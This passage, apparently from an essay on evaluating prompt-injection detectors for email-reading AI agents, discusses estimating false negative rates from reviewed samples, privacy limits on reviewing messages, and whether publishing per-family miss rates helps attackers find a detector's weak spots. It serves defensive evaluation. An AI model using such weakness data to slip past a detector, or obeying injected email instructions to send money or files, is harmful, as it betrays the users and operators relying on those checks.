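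Reviewing the 4,000 passed emails in the example takes about 33 hours at 30 seconds each, and it found one attack. But the team can combine its results from month to month. If it kept finding one missed attack in every 4,000 emails for a year, and the detector and traffic stayed much the same, the interval for the FNR would narrow to roughly 15% to 37%. A small company may not have the resources even for this. It can still report the settings, which takes no extra work, and the false alarms, which somebody usually has to review anyway. It should then state that it has no live estimate of the FNR, instead of using the vendor's figure in its place.

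The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a random sample of passed emails consists almost entirely of harmless private messages. A company can limit the review to employees who have agreed to it, keep the text inside the company and publish only counts. People who agree may receive different email from those who refuse, so the report has to mention the restriction. Removing names before the review also helps, as long as the detector has already scored the original text. If no review is acceptable, the company can still plant attacks to measure the false negative rate for each attack family.

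A table of FNRs by family could also help attackers by showing them where the detector is weakest. This hardly matters for the many detectors that anyone can download, because attackers can run the same test themselves. It matters more for a closed product that limits how often outsiders can query it. Its vendor could give the family rates to customers in confidence and withhold the attack texts and exact threshold from the public. Without those rates, customers couldn't tell which attacks need another defence, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent sends money or files.
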